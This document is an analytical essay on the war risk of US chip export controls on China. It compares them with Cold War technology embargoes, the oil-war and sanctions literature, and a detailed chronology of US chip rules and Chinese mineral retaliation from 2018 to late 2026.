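For more than forty years during the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union. For about twenty of those years, the United States also banned almost all trade with China. Neither country went to war over these restrictions. They are the closest precedents for denying chips to China, though they are imperfect ones.

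### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949 Congress passed an Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. It began work in January 1950, and its members came to include most of NATO and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that compares CoCom with today's chip controls, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

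Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods that members would not sell. They kept separate lists for weapons, atomic energy and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Over the years the dual-use controls covered computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment.

American officials pressed for longer control lists whenever they felt more threatened, as after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They also changed their minds about what to control. The Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department in 1976, argued that the knowledge needed to design and make a product mattered more than the product itself. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. The report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers because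 using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology, reasoning that could have justified controls on almost anything.

The Soviet Union got around CoCom's export control lists by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines' propellers had become much quieter. Investigators discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery, in violation of CoCom's rules.

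It is hard to say how much CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Shortly afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement was letting the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes most of the technology gap to the Soviet economy, which could not make good use of the foreign technology it did obtain.

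CoCom's export controls on the Soviet Union may have been less likely to provoke a war because they were leaky. Leaders have little reason to risk a war over controls that delay their country by a few years and that it can partly evade. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that slow, leaky technology denial can go on for decades without war, but much weaker evidence about an effective cutoff.

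### The embargo on China

The Truman administration at first wanted to keep some trade with communist China. In a 1949 policy paper, NSC 41, its National Security Council recommended controls on a small group of strategic goods and argued against severe restrictions. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* summarises the council's reasons: Britain and other allies would probably not join in, hardship might strengthen support for the new regime, and China would be driven towards the Soviet Union.

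The Korean War ended this policy. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950, and in December the United States embargoed trade with China and froze Chinese assets, the same two measures it had used against Japan. According to a Chinese Communist Party report that Gray cites, the United States and Japan had seized $27 million worth of goods by early January, and the fate of more than $100 million worth from Western Europe was uncertain.

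In 1952 the allies in CoCom adopted tighter controls for China than for the Soviet Union and set up a China Committee, or ChinCom, to run them. The gap became known as the "China differential". The United States had considerable leverage over its partners because Congress had made American aid conditional on their withholding strategic goods. Japan, which had historically relied on China for about a quarter of its imports, promised under heavy American pressure to match the US embargo.

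Allied support for the embargo weakened after the Korean armistice of July 1953. European governments and Japan saw less danger and wanted the trade, and the China differential ended in 1957. That June the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were still defending it as a way to "retard" China's industrial growth and its ability to turn that growth into military action. Officials make a similar case for chip controls today. The United States kept its own embargo until 1971, while its allies' trade with China grew. Britain's rose from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970, and Japan's from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million in 1965.

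China could bear the embargo mainly because it could buy from the Soviet Union instead. The non-communist world's share of China's trade fell from 71% in 1950 to 26% in 1954, while the Soviet share reached about 55% in 1952. Between 1953 and 1957 the Soviets supported 166 industrial enterprises in China, but they also delayed military orders, refused to help with an aluminium factory and a steel plant, and expected rubber and minerals in return. In 1960 Moscow withdrew all its advisers and technicians. By then China could buy from Western Europe and Japan again, so it never lost both groups of suppliers at once.

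China was already fighting American troops when the embargo began, so the embargo cannot have caused that war, and the case can show only whether it made China more willing to widen or prolong the fighting. There is little sign that it did. China signed the armistice while the controls were near their tightest, although Stalin's death in March 1953 and the toll of the fighting probably influenced that decision more than the controls did. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and again in 1958, but the second crisis came a year after the allies had relaxed their controls, which is evidence against the idea that trade restrictions were driving Chinese aggression.

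### What differed from 1941

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar explanation for why the Cold War did not lead to war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a few months before CoCom began work, and from then on both superpowers had growing reason to fear that a war would destroy them. Nuclear weapons are only a partial explanation in China's case. China had no bomb until 1964 and still fought a nuclear-armed United States in Korea, although American nuclear weapons may have kept that war from spreading.

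Neither communist power was running out of anything its armed forces needed to operate. The Soviet Union produced its own oil, coal and steel, so CoCom could slow the development of new Soviet weapons but could not keep existing tanks from running. China was more exposed because it produced little oil until it developed the Daqing field, discovered in 1959, but before then it could buy oil from the Soviet Union. Japan in 1941 had no comparable supplier once the Americans, British and Dutch had all stopped selling it oil.

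The pace of restriction also mattered, though more for the Soviet Union than for China. The Soviet economy had developed with little Western trade, so it had little to lose when the controls began, which fits Copeland's point that a cutoff does most harm to an economy that has adapted to trade. Gradual restriction cannot explain why China held back, because China's losses were sudden and large. A better explanation is that Soviet goods were available to it.

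The Soviet Union and China also had no obvious place to seize to get the embargoed goods. The goods on CoCom's lists came from many factories in North America, Western Europe and Japan, nearly all of them under American protection. The Soviets had seized technology before, when they removed whole factories from Germany after 1945 and took German specialists home with them. But they had already defeated Germany, and what they took did not enable them to keep up with later advances. China could have overrun Hong Kong, but the colony was probably more useful as a British port to trade through.

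Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The lack of a deadline probably mattered a great deal, because Japan's leaders could calculate the month after which they would be unable to fight, while Soviet and Chinese leaders faced no such deadline. If so, the Cold War record is more reassuring about restrictions that slow a rival's progress than about those that cut off something its armed forces need every day.

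### How often states fight to take oil

Oil has caused fewer wars than people commonly think. The political scientist Emily Meierding, writing for Lawfare, reports that countries clashed 180 times between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was thought to contain, oil or natural gas. The clashes ranged from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars. She concludes that countries avoid fighting for oil.

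In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding argues that states rarely go to war to take oil because seizing and exploiting it is difficult. The attacker has to invade, occupy hostile territory, withstand retaliation from other countries and stay on good terms with the oil companies whose skills it needs. She finds that most fighting over oil has been mild and that many supposed oil wars had other causes. She counts only Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as an "oil gambit", her term for a war that a state starts to take another's oil. A state starts one only if it believes foreign oil would help it resist a threat to its existence, has a weak oil producer within reach, and has tried every other way to get more oil or oil revenue.

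That list includes only Iraq, although Japan met these conditions about as well in 1941. There are reasons to exclude Japan, since it had been fighting in China for four years and wanted much more than oil. But including it would double the total from one to two. Meierding's strongest evidence is against the idea that states routinely seize oil because it is valuable. That evidence is less informative about the much rarer case of a state that has just lost most of its oil supply.

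Rosemary Kelanic deals with that situation more directly in "The Petroleum Paradox", an article published alongside one by Meierding in a 2016 journal forum that H-Diplo/ISSF reviewed. She argues that great powers prepare for an oil cutoff before it happens, and that they go further the more their oil needs exceed their production and the more easily an enemy could interrupt their imports. A state with a small shortfall and safe supply routes can stockpile oil or produce more at home. A more exposed state tries to keep friendly governments in control of the oil. A state with a large shortfall and easily interrupted imports is the most likely to seize oilfields. Japan, which depended on its main rival for most of its oil, was at the dangerous extreme on both measures, while the Soviet Union had no shortfall.

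The Arab oil embargo of 1973 fits her account too. Arab producers stopped selling to the United States that October. The Americans had the forces to seize oilfields in the Persian Gulf but chose to wait, and most of the producers lifted the embargo the following March. But the United States still produced most of its own oil, so it could hold out longer than Japan could.

### Do sanctions lead to armed disputes?

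Political scientists have also looked for patterns in much larger sets of cases. Most of them count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. These disputes include full-scale wars, but most are much smaller incidents. *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success* (Petrescu 2010) gives the example of a Nicaraguan coast guard cutter that boarded four Honduran fishing boats in 1995 and arrested their crews. Nicaragua then released most of the crew members.

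Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that the use of military force became significantly more likely after a state imposed sanctions, especially if that state was a democracy. They argue that democratic governments face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own country little, and that the target may take this as a sign of weak resolve and refuse to yield. But the government has committed itself in public and would look foolish if it backed down, so it turns to force.

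The best source for a rough estimate of how often militarized disputes follow sanctions is a doctoral dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009). It examined 639 cases of sanctions between 1971 and 2000 and found that a militarized dispute followed within a year in 183 of them, or 29%.

| Period | Sanctions | Share followed by a dispute | Disputes | Share preceded by a sanction |
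|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 198 | 47% | 598 | 10% |
| 1990–2000 | 441 | 21% | 317 | 40% |

Venteicher concludes that the link between sanctions and force grew stronger after the Cold War. Part of the evidence is that the share of disputes that followed a sanction rose from 10% to 40%. But states were imposing sanctions about four times as often in the 1990s, so that share would probably have risen even if the link had not grown stronger. Over the same period, the chance that any given sanction would lead to a dispute fell by more than half.

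The 29% figure excludes cases like Pearl Harbor, because Venteicher counted only disputes that the sanctioning state began, and Japan was the target of the sanctions. Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation also concerns the government that imposes sanctions. Much of this research is therefore about whether countries like the United States follow sanctions with force, rather than whether their targets respond with force.

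Later studies mostly agree that sanctions and armed disputes tend to occur together. Hyung Min Kim's *Relationship between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict Focusing on Reciprocal Causation* (2020) used data for 1945 to 2001 to estimate the effects in both directions at once, and found that sanctions and conflict each made the other more likely. *Economic Sanctions and Militarized Disputes* (2021) reports a higher risk of conflict between the main sanctioning state and its target from 1950 to 2005. Peterson and Drury's *Sanctioning violence* (2011) found that from 1914 to 2000, states under sanctions were also more likely to face attacks or threats from countries that had not imposed them.

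*The Causality between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict* (2023) examined the period from 1945 to 2014 and found that changes in the worldwide level of sanctions helped to predict changes in the level of disputes only after the Cold War. Because the test used world totals, it cannot show whether the same countries were involved in both the sanctions and the disputes.

Petrescu found the opposite effect in a narrower set of cases. Among countries that had taken part in a militarized dispute, those punished with sanctions by a large country or coalition were 8% less likely to join another dispute within five years. Only 30 countries in her data had received such sanctions. The effect appeared only when the sanctioning side's economy was at least 100 times the size of the target's, so it doesn't show that sanctions between great powers make further disputes less likely.

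### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Governments impose sanctions on countries they are already quarrelling with, which are also the countries they are most likely to fight. Sanctions can therefore appear to raise the risk of conflict even if they have no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hostile pairs of states each have a 20% chance of an armed dispute in a given year, and 900 friendly pairs each have a 1% chance. Half of the hostile pairs and none of the friendly ones have sanctions, which do not change these chances. Of the 50 pairs with sanctions, 10 will have a dispute, or 20%. Of the 950 without, 19 will, or 2%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that sanctions multiply the risk by ten.

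Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this bias: governments that foresee frequent conflict with another state are more willing to sanction it. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the resulting problem for researchers "insurmountable".

Statistical controls can remove some of the bias. After controlling for trade, power, alliances, distance and democracy, Venteicher estimated in his main model for 1990 to 2000 that a sanction raised the odds of a dispute the following year by about 30%, and that a US sanction roughly tripled them. He found no reliable effect in the equivalent model for all countries in 1971 to 1989, even though almost half of the sanctions in those years preceded a dispute. None of these controls measures how angry two governments were with each other before the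 sanctions began.

The data are also biased in the other direction. A government that thinks an embargo will start a war may decide not to impose it, as Roosevelt did with oil for two years. A target that fears sanctions may also give in before they start. Petrescu mentions that Yugoslavia withdrew its troops from Albania in 1921 after the League of Nations threatened sanctions. The most dangerous embargoes may therefore be missing from the data.

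Sanctions can also prevent wars, at least in theory. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions can remove a state's motive for preventive war by slowing its rival's growth. According to the summary in Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, they find that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, but very weak or very destructive ones can raise it. The lecture notes *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict* attribute the danger of very destructive sanctions to a commitment problem, in which the state imposing them gains so much from its rival's weakness that it cannot credibly promise to lift them. Japan's leaders saw the oil embargo in much this way.

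McCormack and Pascoe used the 2014 Western sanctions on Russia as an example and thought the sanctions had probably prevented further escalation in Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 shows that any such effect was temporary. *Can Sanctions Deter Wars?*, by Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, models Ukraine's decision to trade less with Russia after 2014. In the model, this decision reduced the economic damage a war would do to Ukraine, but made a full-scale war more likely because there was less trade to lose. The model deals with economic incentives, and Moscow's political aims in Ukraine may have mattered far more.

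### When leading powers restrict trade

The statistical studies group great powers with small countries, and serious embargoes with minor ones. Dong Jung Kim's *Compound Containment* (2022) covers only leading powers that were already using military measures to contain a challenger. Kim examines when they also restricted trade to weaken the challenger, a combination he calls compound containment.

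Dong Jung Kim argues that whether a leading power restricts trade with a challenger depends on which side can more easily find other trading partners. Restrictions hurt both countries, so they make sense to the leading power only if the challenger loses more. The leading power will therefore restrict trade if it can replace what it loses and the challenger cannot, but if the reverse is true it will keep trading, however worried it is. Kim argues that this explains his cases better than the influence of business groups or leaders' faith that trade brings peace.

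The table lists his cases and adds whether war followed, which his theory does not try to predict.

| Leading power and challenger | Trade restrictions | War between them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1914 | Largely absent | Yes |
| United States and Japan, 1939–1941 | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1947–1950 | Yes | No |
| United States and Soviet Union, last year of the Carter administration | Yes | No |
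| United States and Soviet Union under Reagan, to 1985 | Largely absent, though CoCom continued | No |
| United States and China, 2009–2016 | Largely absent | No |

War followed in one of the three cases with restrictions and in one of the three without. Britain was still trading with Germany when they went to war in 1914, and American restrictions on the Soviet Union did not lead to war. If, as the theory holds, leading powers restrict trade mainly when the challenger cannot trade elsewhere, they will tend to do so when restrictions cause the most damage and so perhaps most tempt the challenger to fight.

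### Is there a base rate?

Dong Jung Kim's three cases are too few to give a usable estimate of how often a great power goes to war after a rival cuts it off from something vital. One of the three ended in war. Even if the cases were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1% to 91%, and two of them involve the same pair of countries. Adding the 1950 embargo on China would lower the rate to one in four, but only by counting a country that was already at war with the United States as a case of peace.

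The 29% from Venteicher's dissertation is more precise but measures something different, because it includes mere threats of force and counts only disputes that the sanctioning side started. Meierding's 180 clashes are no more useful here, since few of the countries involved had lost their oil supply.

The record suggests that withholding technology from a great power does not normally lead to war, and the Soviet case shows that such a policy can last for decades. Among the cases here, only Japan lost a supply that its armed forces used every day, had no other seller to turn to, and had an oilfield close enough to seize. There have been too few embargoes of this kind to calculate how often they lead to war, so an estimate of the danger from chip denial has to rest mostly on how closely China's position resembles Japan's.

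## US chip controls and China's answers, 2018 to December 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2018. It has mostly tightened its rules, but has occasionally loosened them in return for something. China at first responded with protests and a few narrow measures. Since 2023 it has increasingly responded by withholding minerals that American industry needs, which led the United States to change its policy in 2025.

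### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm that had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE, which needed American chips, stopped its main operations within a month. China's president, Xi Jinping, asked President Donald Trump to look into the case, and Trump let ZTE reopen that summer after it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

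Huawei was harder to stop because it designed its own phone chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that exporters may supply only with a licence, but Huawei kept TSMC, its most important supplier. In 2020 the department closed this gap by claiming authority over foreign factories. Any factory that used American machines or software now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the next year.

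In December 2020 the Commerce Department also blacklisted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By then the Dutch government, under American pressure, had kept ASML from delivering its most advanced machine to China. Beijing had announced its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies in May 2019, but it named none until 2023, when it listed two American arms makers that had sold weapons to Taiwan.

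### What the October 2022 rules measured

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules that applied to China as a whole. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and goods for supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits. The first was a score for processing power:

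trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits ≥ 4,800

A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so multiplying operations per second by the numbers' length in bits puts different kinds of calculation on one scale. Nvidia's A100, then the most widely used AI chip, could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. BIS now calls this score total processing performance, or TPP. BIS set the second limit, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second, the A100's speed. The limit mattered because chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly.

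The rules also restricted equipment for Chinese fabs that could make processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory. (Smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing technology.) Americans needed a licence to support production at such fabs, and American suppliers withdrew staff from some of them within days. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

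BIS said it wanted to keep China from using these chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own population. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, where it had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Denying chips to weapons laboratories would satisfy BIS's aim, but Sullivan's broader aim requires slowing a whole industry, and Chinese officials have taken his to be the real one.

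China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In July, days after the Dutch government published its restrictions, China announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics.

### Closing gaps, 2023 to January 2025

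Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rules by making two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They kept the processing power of the A100 and its successor, the H100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS stopped considering connection speed, so a high TPP alone was enough to require a licence. It also limited processing power relative to chip size, which made it harder to stay within the rules by combining many small chips. BIS extended the controls to the Middle East and to overseas companies with headquarters in China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. It also blacklisted two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export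 Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Three days after BIS announced the rules, China said it would require export licences for certain kinds of graphite, a battery material.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. Fast memory helps more in running a finished model than in training one, so the H20 was poor for training but good for serving users.

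| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free to sell until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | BIS normally refuses |

The scores follow from Nvidia's published speeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and the H800, but its memory is larger and faster.

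The 2023 rule barred chip exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese companies. As a result, companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand built data centres to serve Chinese customers, which helped make those countries some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

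On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time. The bureau also blacklisted about 140 companies, most of them in China. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States outright, rather than requiring licences for them. In the same announcement, it barred exports of any goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users.

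China could do this because it also controls chokepoints. It produced 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In its last week, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required licences for advanced chips worldwide and placed new controls on the weights of some AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Nothing replaced it for eighteen months, and companies in Southeast Asia kept adding computing capacity that Chinese firms could rent.

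### Rare earths and the Busan truce

In April 2025 Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and aircraft. Some Western carmakers soon had to halt production. Also in April, the United States stopped sales of the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how it reversed that decision three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese magnets.

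Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible hidden controls in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing had complained for years that the United States was withholding chips, but it preferred that its companies buy Chinese chips even after the H20 became available again.

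In late September BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which may have brought thousands more companies under the controls. On 9 October China responded by announcing its widest export controls yet. It added five rare earths and dozens of pieces of refining technology to its control list, and ordered closer checks on sales for use in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Foreign producers that used Chinese materials would also have to comply, so China was now claiming authority over factories abroad, as BIS had done with TSMC in 2020.

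Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. Trump reduced tariffs, and Xi agreed to keep exporting rare earths, buy American soybeans again and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. The United States suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). China suspended its October controls. It also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, but kept its bar on supplying American military users.

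The truce also rested on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep shipping minerals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). Each side soon had grounds for complaint. American officials repeatedly said magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller amounts than expected.

### The H200 licences

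In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule covering chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau's default had been to refuse licences for chips this powerful, but it would now judge each application for a chip below both limits on its merits. AMD's MI325X, also named in the rule, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau appears to have chosen the TPP limit to let that chip through and keep Blackwell chips out.

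Financial Express (2026) lists the main conditions on sales. They could not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that there had to be safeguards on remote access. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going to China, and the government charged its 25% as an import tariff when they entered. It probably used this route because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

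From December 2025 to May 2026 the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released and Head Topics reported. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

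Beijing was by then deciding import applications one at a time. In August it allowed ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent to import their first H200s, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and around 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express, citing Reuters.

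The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 for each waiting chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Kessler's statement also makes it unlikely that Nvidia delivered most of them before July. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the sales, or the figure includes orders as well as chips in warehouses. Even so, Beijing was almost certainly holding back a large quantity. In 1941 Japan had licences for oil but could not get the dollars released, whereas these Chinese companies had licences and money, but their own government kept the chips out.

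### The rule on rented compute

Three events in early November 2026 strengthened the case in Washington for tighter controls. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most prominent opponent of the controls, resigned on 12 November over extramarital affairs. One was with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States had been investigating for suspected chip smuggling. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which China denies. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was also complaining that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chips.

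BIS announced its new rule on 15 November, published the text the next day and put it into force on 19 November. In an unusual admission, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now requires in place of "artificial intelligence".)

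The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will judge applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose.

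"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so the limit equals 758 of them. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 750. This is about 37% of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, and a tiny fraction of the clusters at leading American laboratories. A Chinese company can still rent enough to run a modest service or experiment with small models, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

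To prevent users from staying below the limit by spreading work across several data centres, BIS adds together sites that share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Users could still rent many small, separate clusters, but these would be of little use for training a large model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing under the export control system.

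Chinese companies may still use any amount of foreign compute for the systems that recommend videos or products, which are central to ByteDance's business. They can also keep renting from data centres in the United States, according to The Business Times. The US government can monitor those data centres more easily than those abroad, and could cut off a customer there without asking another government.

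Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. BIS also claims that many of them have been breaking the law since October 2023, because chips bought to serve a Chinese company were in effect "for" that company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that power. Morrison Foerster call the claim contestable. A court may eventually have to settle it, but few data centre owners will want to test it in court while they depend on Nvidia for their next chips.

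The rule disrupted business at once. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its next-generation AI model could take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres than planned.

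### Nvidia's halt, the Shenzhen summit and the minerals ban

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s and related licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's sales forecast no longer included them. Nvidia did not explain the decision or say how long it would last, but both governments had given it good reason to stop. Beijing was blocking deliveries, and Congress was preparing to investigate the company. Within two days, it had become harder for China to get large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, either by buying them or by renting them abroad.

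China's Commerce Ministry responded the same day, expressing "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and saying China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also said that the rule went against understandings between Trump and Xi, and asked for talks. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told The Business Times that Washington was presenting the rule as closing a loophole. That would let American officials argue that they had kept the bargain on new restrictions, though a Chinese company that had been renting 10,000 chips in Malaysia would lose just as much either way.

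Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. They held talks on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Xi reportedly said that the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve and that "escalation should be prevented". The leaders agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them.

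On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump intervened. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba the same day, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. Huang's return did not restart H200 shipments, which reports over the following days still described as stopped.

Beijing could easily have retaliated that week by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

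The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several explanations. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the American government worked out what it wanted. Xi is expected to win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, so he has reason to avoid a crisis abroad. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Huang had reassured Chinese leaders. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could escalate again if Washington went further. He did not see the extension as a reward for Huang's return.

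Zhao's account fits the terms of the extension best. Beijing gave up very little, because the new suspension runs for only two months, compared with a year for the first. Beijing can also wait to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule, which will not be clear until data centres have applied for licences.

The United States has since given China new grounds for complaint. On 25 November its trade representative proposed a 20% tariff on most Chinese goods because of excess factory capacity, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The rate could rise to 40% if China does not address American concerns. Thirteen other economies, including Japan and the European Union, face similar tariffs. American officials have reportedly said that total tariffs will stay within the level agreed in the truce.

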